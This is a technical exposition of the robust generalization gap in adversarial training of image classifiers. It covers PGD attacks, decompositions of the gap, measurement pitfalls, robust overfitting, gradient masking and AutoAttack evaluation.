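# The robust generalization gap as a regularisation target in adversarial training

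## The losses involved and why their gap is a training target

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the class it assigns. It works far better on training examples than on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: a network fits its training images fully, even under attack, but classifies only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Researchers usually call this shortfall the robust generalization gap. Many have tried to shrink it by adding a penalty, or regulariser, to the training loss to discourage some property of the model associated with a large gap. Papers differ about which two losses to subtract, and the choice determines what a penalty on the difference can achieve.

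### Classifiers, losses and the perturbation budget

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each of several classes. Its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, written together as $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is small when the classifier does well on an example. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$:

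$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The loss is 0.105 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when the probability is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1. The loss has no upper bound, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average.

The clean loss is the average of $\ell$ over unaltered inputs, either the training examples or validation examples held out from training. Theoretical papers mostly use the expected loss over the distribution the data come from (the "population risk"). Nobody can compute it, so the validation average serves as an estimate.

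An attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby $x'$. The perturbation budget limits how far $x'$ can be from $x$. It consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius $\epsilon$, which caps it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any single colour value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is $\ell_\infty$ with radius 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. A radius means little without its norm, because the same change can have very different sizes under different norms. Shifting all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, some 55 times the $\ell_\infty$ radius.

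The robust loss is the average of the highest loss the attacker can cause within the budget. For $n$ examples, with $\delta_i$ for the attacker's change to the $i$-th input,

$$L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i} \, \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i), \qquad \text{where every } \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

*Ignition Phase* (2025) gives the same definition but replaces the average with an expectation over the data distribution. The maximum is inside the sum, so the attacker, who knows the model's weights, picks the worst change for each input separately. Experimenters often also report robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

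### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise the robust loss on the training set. Under the same limit on every $\delta_i$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i} \, \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The outer minimum is over weights and the inner maximum is over changes to the inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formula central to the subject in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They pointed out that earlier attacks roughly solve the inner problem and earlier defences roughly solve the whole problem. If the robust loss is close to zero, no attack within the budget succeeds on those inputs.

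The inner maximum is hard to find because a deep network's loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and no practical algorithm is sure to find the highest. The quickest approximation, the fast gradient sign method, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss.) Against an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD runs as follows.

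1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ inside the allowed region around the original input $x$.
2. With the weights held fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current input $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge. Pixels must also stay within the valid colour range.
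5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and take the final point as the attacked input.

In a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y)\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 colour levels each and a radius of 8 levels. A pixel with original value 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step moves the pixel to 127. The second would move it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

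Once PGD has produced attacked versions of a batch of training inputs, the training procedure computes the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights and takes an ordinary gradient descent step. This step may not lower the robust loss, because the worst-case inputs change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks break both conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. They defend the method with empirical evidence that the loss on attacked training inputs fell steadily in their runs.

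PGD can therefore only underestimate the robust loss. The evidence in that paper is mixed on how large the underestimate is. Restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images produced final losses that clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much higher peak. But the paper's CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, with the same weights and the same budget. Any measured robust loss depends on the attack used, as does any gap computed from it. A stronger attack raises the robust loss on both training and validation data, so it is hard to predict whether the gap between them will grow or shrink.

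### The total gap and its two parts

Three numbers matter for what follows. Write $C$ for the clean training loss, $R$ for the robust training loss and $V$ for the robust validation loss. Call $V - C$ the total gap (a label of convenience, not a standard term). Adding and subtracting $R$ splits it exactly:

$$\underbrace{V - C}_{\text{total gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{R - C}_{\text{attack increase}} \;+\; \underbrace{V - R}_{\text{robust generalization gap}}.$$

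Take an invented model with a clean training loss of 0.10, a robust training loss of 0.60 and a robust validation loss of 1.50. The total gap is 1.40, made up of an attack increase of 0.50 and a robust generalization gap of 0.90. In terms of probabilities, the model typically gives the correct class about 0.90 on a clean training image, 0.55 once the attacker has altered that image, and 0.22 on an attacked image it has never seen. (These are geometric means, which is what an average of logarithms turns into.)

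The attack increase is the difference in loss on the same examples with and without the attacker. It cannot be negative, because the attacker can leave an example unchanged. It requires only training data, so one can estimate it on every batch and take its gradient. The robust generalization gap is the loss under attack on unseen examples minus that on training examples. It can have either sign in a finite sample, but it is normally positive and large after long adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* describes robust overfitting, in which the robust loss rises on test data while still falling on training data. One cannot calculate the gap from the training set alone, because it depends on examples the model has not seen.

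The robust generalization gap can be large even when the attack increase is small. A short lemma in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. It uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, and a function whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input distance. An attacker with radius $\rho$ can then add at most $L\rho$ to any prediction error, so the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{C} + L\rho)^2$, where $C$ is the clean training loss. Suppose the labels carry irreducible noise with variance 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.04 and $L\rho = 0.1$. The robust training loss is then at most $(0.2 + 0.1)^2 = 0.09$, so the attack increase is at most 0.05. But no function can have an expected loss on new data below the noise level of 0.25, attacked or not, so the robust generalization gap is at least 0.16. The function is smooth and barely reacts to the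 attacker, but it has fitted the noise in the training labels. A penalty on sensitivity to the input could reduce the attack increase to zero here without fixing that problem.

### What papers mean by "robust generalization gap"

Most papers define the robust generalization gap as $V - R$, and the theoretical ones use the expected loss in place of the validation loss. This definition appears in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024), *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024), *Bridging the Gap* (2024), and the paper by More and colleagues.

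Experimental papers tend to measure the gap in accuracy instead of loss, so they subtract the test value from the training value. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a gap of 41 points for one network on CIFAR-10, with 84% training robustness and 43% test robustness. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) plots the same difference, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures it with 10-step PGD. The accuracy gap and the loss gap need not change together, because a misclassified image counts as one error however wrong the prediction is, while its cross-entropy can keep increasing. Penalties use losses because accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

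In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) use "robust generalization gap" to mean the difference between a model's robust test error and its standard test error, the error on unaltered inputs. They reproduce CIFAR-10 learning curves on which robust training error is almost zero, robust test error is nearly 50% and standard test error is a little under 20%. The gap on those curves is about 30 points by their definition, but close to 50 by the common one, which subtracts robust training error from robust test error.

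The difference in meaning also affects how to read Shi and colleagues' main conclusion, that a robust generalization gap is "inevitable". It is inevitable that a model does no better on attacked inputs than on clean ones, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged. Under the usual definition, the conclusion would mean that adversarial training must always do worse on attacked new data than on attacked training data, which they do not claim. They prove that networks exist with arbitrarily small robust training error and good robust test error, provided the classes are well separated, the labels are reliable and the radius is small.

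Another gap compares two models on clean data, with no attack at test time. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, define the "cross generalization gap" as the clean test loss of an adversarially trained model minus that of a standard model. For a linear classifier and data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, they prove that this gap can grow with the number of training examples, and that it always does when the perturbation radius exceeds the distance of the cloud centres from zero along every coordinate. This result concerns clean loss and does not show that more data widens the difference between robust training loss and robust validation loss. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) makes a similar comparison between models and calls it the generalization gap between algorithms.

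To show how much the meanings differ, suppose the clean validation loss is 0.45 for the invented model and 0.25 for a standard model with the same architecture and data.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust validation loss against robust training loss | 1.50 − 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Robust validation loss against clean validation loss | 1.50 − 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Clean validation loss of the robust model against that of the standard model | 0.45 − 0.25 | 0.20 |
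| Robust validation loss against clean training loss (total gap) | 1.50 − 0.10 | 1.40 |

The phrase "robust generalization gap" is best kept for the comparison in the top row, the commonest meaning.

### From a gap to a training objective

What anyone wants from adversarial training is a low robust loss on new data. The case for going after a gap comes from rearranging the definition:

$$C + (V - C) = V.$$

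Robust validation loss, the quantity that matters, equals clean training loss plus the total gap. Minimising that sum would therefore minimise robust validation loss.

As it stands this is useless, because the total gap contains $V$. One could of course compute $V$ on the validation set and train on it directly, but the validation examples would then be training examples and would no longer reveal anything about new data. The way round is to find a quantity $U(\theta)$ that one can compute from the weights and the training set and that is never smaller than the gap. Then

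$$C + U \;\ge\; C + (V - C) = V,$$

and the left-hand side is an ordinary function of the weights, open to gradient descent. Driving it down pushes down a ceiling on the robust validation loss. Theorems that supply such a ceiling generally cover the expected robust loss and hold with high probability over the draw of the training set, so a particular validation average may sit slightly above it.

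One can also start with the robust training loss $R$ and add a bound on the robust generalization gap $V - R$ alone, since $R + (V - R) = V$. The bound then has less to cover (0.90 in the example instead of 1.40), but this requires running an attack during training.

A decomposition in Wang and colleagues explains why theorists concentrate on $V - R$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that training produces, $\bar\theta$ the weights with the lowest robust training loss and $\theta^*$ the weights with the lowest expected robust loss. Write $R_S$ for robust loss on the training sample and $R_D$ for its expectation. The amount by which training falls short of the best possible result is

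$$R_D(\hat\theta) - R_D(\theta^*) = [R_D(\hat\theta) - R_S(\hat\theta)] + [R_S(\hat\theta) - R_S(\bar\theta)] + [R_S(\bar\theta) - R_S(\theta^*)] + [R_S(\theta^*) - R_D(\theta^*)].$$

The last bracket averages to zero over samples, because $\theta^*$ does not depend on the sample drawn. The bracket before it is zero or negative, because $\bar\theta$ minimises the loss on the sample. That leaves the robust generalization gap and an optimisation gap, which is the difference between the training loss achieved and the lowest possible training loss. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which the optimisation gap is small, so they treat the generalization gap as the main obstacle.

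A loose bound is useful in training only if it tends to fall when the gap falls. Suppose the invented model has a clean training loss of 0.10 and a true total gap of 1.40, and a bound gives $U = 3.0$, so the objective is 0.10 + 3.0 = 3.10. A change of weights then raises the clean training loss to 0.60 and lowers the bound to 2.0, while the true gap falls only to 1.20. The objective improves from 3.10 to 2.60, but the robust validation loss rises from 1.50 to 1.80. The model is worse, even though the guarantee still holds because 1.80 is below 2.60.

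Many penalties in use also cover only part of the gap. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a common design, which adds to the clean loss a penalty on changes in the model's output near each training example. This penalty acts on the attack increase. According to the thesis, invariance around the training examples does not guarantee invariance around new ones. The smooth function that had fitted noise shows how large the rest of the gap can be.

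### Why the gap cannot be the whole objective

Minimising the gap alone is not enough, because a useless classifier can have no gap. A classifier that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 1/10 has a loss of $-\ln(1/10) = \ln 10 \approx 2.303$ on every training or validation example, clean or attacked. Its clean training loss, robust training loss and robust validation loss are therefore equal, so the attack increase, the robust generalization gap and the total gap are all zero. With equal numbers in each class, this classifier does no better than chance. The invented model has a total gap of 1.40 but a much lower robust validation loss.

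Real networks do end up near this solution. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD converged to predicting one fixed class for every input, although the same networks could learn an accurate classifier from clean data. These networks were minimising the robust loss, not a gap, and lacked the capacity to do better. Because an attack cannot change a fixed prediction, an objective made of a gap alone would drive large networks to it too.

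Even working methods can have a small robust generalization gap without high test robustness. In the experiments of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, adversarial training with early stopping had the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness. Training stopped near epoch 100 of 200, with training robustness at around 60%, so the gap was small partly because training robustness was low. The paper concludes that narrowing the gap helps only when training robustness is also high. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) makes the same point about theory, where there is so far no guarantee that a procedure with a controlled gap has a low loss of either kind.

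A growing gap can also mislead, because it is no cause for concern when both losses are falling and the clean loss is falling faster. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) took networks already robust to $\ell_2$ attacks and fine-tuned them to resist a second type of attack as well. The difference between robust loss and clean loss grew during fine-tuning in every run, with or without a regulariser. Without a regulariser, the clean loss fell but the robust loss rose, whereas adding one helped to bring down both. The gap alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

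### What the penalty weight does

Training objectives usually multiply the penalty by a number, the penalty weight $w$. Applied to the exact total gap, it gives

$$J_w = C + w(V - C) = wV - (w - 1)C.$$

At $w = 1$ the objective is the robust validation loss, and at $w = 0$ it is the clean training loss, as in ordinary training. Between 0 and 1 it is a weighted average of the two with positive coefficients, so a model that improves on both losses always scores better.

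Above 1, the coefficient of $C$ is negative, so for any given robust validation loss, the objective falls as the clean training loss rises. This is easy to miss in the first form of the equation, where $C$ appears with a plus sign. We can compare the invented model, here called A, with a model B that is worse on both losses and with the constant predictor.

| Model | Clean training loss | Robust validation loss | Total gap | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ |
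|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Constant predictor | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

At a weight of 1 or below, A has the lowest objective. Above 1.25, B has a lower objective than A, only because B fits the training data worse. From about 1.57 the constant predictor also has a lower objective than A, and at a weight of 2 it has the lowest of the three. As the weight grows further, the clean loss matters less relative to the gap, and the objective approaches the gap-only target.

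A published weight above 1 is not necessarily too large, because nobody trains on the exact total gap. The right weight depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gap it replaces. If a bound is always twice the true gap, a weight of 0.5 on the bound acts like a weight of 1 on the gap, and a weight of 1 on the bound is already too large. Wu and Li, for example, derive their penalty from an approximate upper bound on the robust loss, and they give it an adjustable weight because the regularisation "may be too strong" otherwise.

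A penalty that covers only part of the gap can instead make the objective too small. Suppose the penalty is exactly the attack increase, 0.50 in the invented model. With a weight of 1, the objective is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, the robust training loss, which leaves out the robust generalization gap of 0.90. A weight of 2.8 raises the objective to 0.10 + 2.8 × 0.50 = 1.50, the same as the robust validation loss. But the two match only at the model's current parameters, and the objective's gradient is still that of $2.8R - 1.8C$, which can point in quite a different direction from the gradient of $V$. After the next update, the two parts of the gap will have changed, probably by different amounts, and a weight of 2.8 will no longer make the objective equal the robust validation loss.

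## Measuring the gap on held-out data

A large robust generalization gap can stay hidden unless the model is attacked on held-out examples. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, demonstrate this with a constructed classifier. If an input lies within the perturbation radius of a training example, the classifier returns that example's label. Otherwise it returns the answer of an ordinary classifier, which is accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack. So long as examples of different classes are more than two radii apart, no attack on the training examples succeeds, and accuracy on clean new data is high. Only attacks on new data reveal the weakness. Li and Li prove that the construction needs extra parameters roughly in proportion to the number of training examples times the input dimension. A classifier that is robust on new data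 can need exponentially many in the dimension, which they suggest may be why adversarial training produces classifiers that are robust only on the training data.

### The procedure

1. Before training, set aside some training examples for validation. Keep the test set apart from both.
2. Fix the perturbation budget and every detail of the attack, including its number of steps, step size and restarts.
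3. Draw a fixed random sample of the remaining training examples, as large as the validation set.
4. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights, usually one per pass through the training data, or epoch), compute the clean loss on both samples. Then attack both in the same way and compute the robust loss.
5. From these losses, compute the robust generalization gap and the attack increase.
6. When every choice is final, attack the test set once and report the result.

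Measuring the gap takes little computation compared with adversarial training. Attacking an image with 10 steps of PGD, the standard gradient attack, takes about ten forward and backward passes, and training on the result takes one more. For a training set of 49,000 images, attacking two samples of 1,000 after each epoch adds about 4% to the computation.

A sample of 1,000 is enough to follow a trend but not to separate methods with similar robust accuracy. At a robust accuracy of 53%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a test set of 10,000. Results also vary between training runs, so *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of the gap over ten runs at each perturbation budget, using 1,000 training images of handwritten digits.

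Gaps measured at different perturbation radii are not comparable. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) report in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that overfitting worsens as the radius grows from zero and then eases. They attribute the easing to the difficulty of the task, since at a large radius the network cannot fit even its training images well, which narrows the gap between training and held-out performance.

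### Choices that distort the gap

The training and validation figures should differ only in the examples used to compute them. This rule is usually broken by taking the robust training loss from the training log because it is already recorded there. The logged loss is averaged over weights that changed during the epoch, and it is often computed with a weaker attack, on randomly altered images, and with the network in training mode rather than evaluation mode.

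Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, trained with one random start per attack but evaluated with five, keeping the worst result. Both choices are reasonable, but subtracting a one-start training loss from a five-start validation loss would overstate the generalization gap, because the evaluation attack is stronger. Suppose the invented model's robust training loss is 0.52 with one start, as logged during training, and 0.60 with five. With a validation loss of 1.50, using the logged value gives a gap of 0.98 instead of 0.90.

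The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter attacked one network with another group's 20-step PGD code and measured a robust error of 42.3%. Their own 10-step attack on the same network gave 43.2%.

Training code usually shifts and flips images at random (data augmentation). The altered images tend to be harder than the originals, so leaving augmentation on for the training sample and off for the validation sample makes the gap look too small. The simplest fix is to turn it off for both. Leaving it on for both is also consistent, but this measures the loss on altered images and adds random noise to the estimate.

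Both samples should go through the network in evaluation mode. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales internal values, then uses averages stored during training, as it would in deployment. In training mode it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. Training mode would also change the stored averages, and so alter the model being measured.

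Pang and colleagues studied a related choice, whether to put the network in training or evaluation mode while creating attacked images for training. Across six architectures, evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points. They recommend evaluation mode because training mode mixes statistics from every intermediate step of the attack into the averages that the network later uses.

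Validation loss and accuracy can be best at different checkpoints, because a few misclassified images with growing losses can raise the loss while accuracy is still improving. It is worth recording both and deciding before training which one to use for selecting the model.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues ran adversarial training to completion on four image datasets and showed that robust overfitting is common. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 of 200. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly afterwards, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while robust training loss kept falling. As robust test error rose, clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

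| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

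The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The ImageNet experiment continued training an existing network, and its error fluctuated far more than that of the other experiments.

Rice and colleagues tried four schedules that smoothed out the drop in learning rate. All led to robust overfitting, even though the timing suggests that the drop causes it, and none reached as low an error as the abrupt schedule did at its best. On SVHN, robust test error began to rise before any drop, which they attribute to a lower starting rate. Larger networks also overfit. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best error to 41.8% and the final error to 48.8%, which still left a rise of 7 points.

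Yu and colleagues looked for the cause of robust overfitting by changing the training data at epoch 100. Removing the images whose loss under attack was below 1.5 greatly reduced the overfitting, but keeping those images and no longer attacking them did not. The researchers conclude that robust overfitting comes from the images the network already fits well, not from the perturbations added to them.

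Li and Li, among others, use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap itself. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes a sharp fall in robustness during training, for instance after the first drop in learning rate, that leaves a large gap. The distinction between the gap and the fall matters when reading a learning curve. If robust validation loss levels off while robust training loss keeps falling, the gap widens, but stopping earlier would not help.

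### Early stopping and the other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that performs best on validation data. Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network, a ResNet-18. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" also found that much of the apparent progress in training methods came from early stopping. TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the model's predictions, had a published robust error of 43.4%. Training it to the end raised the error to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% at its best checkpoint, with the same architecture and attack as the published TRADES figure. The 43.4% and 42.3% figures both come from checkpoints chosen on test data, so the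 comparison is fair, but both errors are slightly too low.

The other remedies tested on the ResNet-18 were penalties on the size of the weights, two kinds of data augmentation, and extra data. The augmentations were cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The extra data were 500,000 images that a standard classifier had labelled.

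| Remedy | Final robust test error | Lowest robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra data | 47.1% | 40.2% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 51.4% for the final error with the $\ell_2$ penalty, but the rise of 8.8 points listed beside it matches 55.2%.)

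No remedy run to the end did better than early stopping. Strong weight penalties closed the gap completely, but only by making the network worse on both training and test data. Extra data combined with early stopping was the only clear improvement. Even there, the figure of 40.2% needs some caution, because robust test error ranged over almost 10 points after training had settled. The lowest point of such a noisy curve, picked on the test set, partly reflects luck.

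Early stopping leaves much of the problem unsolved. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) splits the error of adversarially trained networks on clean test images into variance, which measures how much predictions change with the choice of training set, and bias, the error that remains in the average prediction. Early stopping reduced the variance but slightly increased the bias, which made up more of the error. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training and early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

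### Weak attacks and gradient masking

An attack that misses the worst perturbation understates the robust loss, and the error can be larger for one training method than for another. Pang and colleagues tested a method that ends some attacks early during training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%. Robust accuracy fell by only 0.4 points against 10-step PGD, from 53.6% to 53.2%, but by 2.5 points against a stronger set of attacks, from 48.5% to 46.0%.

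The extreme case is gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but the network's gradients are of little use for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences published at one conference and found that seven relied on such gradients. Some gradients were missing or wrong because the network contained operations without a derivative, some varied because the network used randomness at test time, and others vanished or exploded in very deep computations.

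Masking can come from nothing more than the scale of the outputs. A network computes a score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \ell = -(1 - p_y)(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_{\text{other}}).$$

If the correct class leads by 5, then $1 - p_y$ is about 0.007, and the gradient has a usable sign for every pixel. Multiplying all scores by 100 does not change any classification, but it raises the lead to 500 and lowers the other class's probability to below $10^{-217}$. Single-precision arithmetic stores that as zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move.

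If the attack fails on every example, robust loss equals clean loss on both samples, so the measured attack increase is zero and only the clean generalization gap remains. A penalty on the gap that makes the attack fail merely by inflating the scores would therefore look like an excellent regulariser.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs that gradients are not masked: gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, more steps and larger radii should help the attacker, and an attack with unlimited perturbation should always succeed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, so a network can pass such checks and still be harder to attack with gradients than it should be.

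### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a standard test called AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with a step of twice the radius and, at set checkpoints, halve it and return to the best point so far if too few recent steps have raised the loss. One of them maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form this is

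$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 0 and −2 with the first class correct, it equals −5/7. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −500/700, the same value, so the trick above no longer hides anything. AutoAttack uses a variant aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that work, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 networks show the benefit of combining different attacks.

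| Robust accuracy | Network of Rice and colleagues | Network of Atzmon and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD variant on cross-entropy | 57.00% | 79.67% |
| PGD variant on DLR | 53.43% | 41.16% |
| FAB | 53.83% | 40.73% |
| Square Attack | 61.37% | 47.99% |
| All four | 53.42% | 40.22% |

On the second network, the gradient attack on cross-entropy does far worse than random search, a clear sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein found that the network's gradients were zero for almost every pixel until they scaled the scores down. Of the 49 deterministic models they tested, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. The robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' network fell from a reported 58% to 53.42%, so even a careful PGD evaluation had overstated it.

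AutoAttack is too slow to run at every checkpoint, since an image that withstands its attacks can take 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries. It also reports accuracy, and its DLR and FAB attacks do not give a robust loss because they search for a wrong class rather than the highest cross-entropy. A practical compromise is to track the gap in loss with PGD and run AutoAttack on samples of training and validation data at a few checkpoints. If the two rank models very differently, the PGD figures are suspect.

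Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, and an attack designed for a particular defence can reduce robust accuracy further than a standard one. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) reports such an attack on its own defence for models that link images and text. Robust accuracy fell from 27.48% under PGD to 23.62% under the tailored attack on classes used in training, and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new classes. The gap between the two groups shrank from 11.8 to 10.0 percentage points, although the model was unchanged. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, accounts for later attacks by listing the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack result. It does this for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

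### What to do with the held-out loss

Early stopping requires fewer resources than any other use of validation data. It needs one training run and attacks on the held-out images at each checkpoint, and those images cannot be used for training.

Tuning a setting such as a penalty weight requires full adversarial training runs for each candidate value, so trying five values three times each takes fifteen runs. Tuning can affect results more than the method under study. Pang and colleagues raised one network's PGD accuracy from 49.5% to 56.6% by changing only the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty on its weights, from $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

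Bilevel optimisation replaces this trial and error with a gradient. Write $\lambda$ for a setting and $J(\theta, \lambda)$ for the training objective. The aim is to solve

$$\min_\lambda V(\theta^*(\lambda)), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_\theta J(\theta, \lambda),$$

where $V$ is the robust validation loss. The setting affects $V$ only through the trained weights, so the chain rule gives $dV/d\lambda = \nabla_\theta V \cdot d\theta^*/d\lambda$. To find the last factor, one differentiates each training step $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \partial J/\partial\theta$ with respect to $\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

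$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\lambda} = \left(I - \eta \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta^2}\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{d\lambda} - \eta \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\lambda}.$$

In an example with a single weight $\theta$, let $J = \tfrac12(\theta - 2)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$ and $V = \tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$. At $\lambda = 0$, training settles at $\theta = 2$, where $V$ is 0.5. The exact solution is $\theta^* = 2/(1 + \lambda)$, whose derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is −2 at $\lambda = 0$, so $dV/d\lambda = (2 - 1) \times (-2) = -2$. Since this is negative, the penalty weight $\lambda$ should rise. Raising it to 0.2 lowers $\theta^*$ to 1.67 and $V$ to 0.22.

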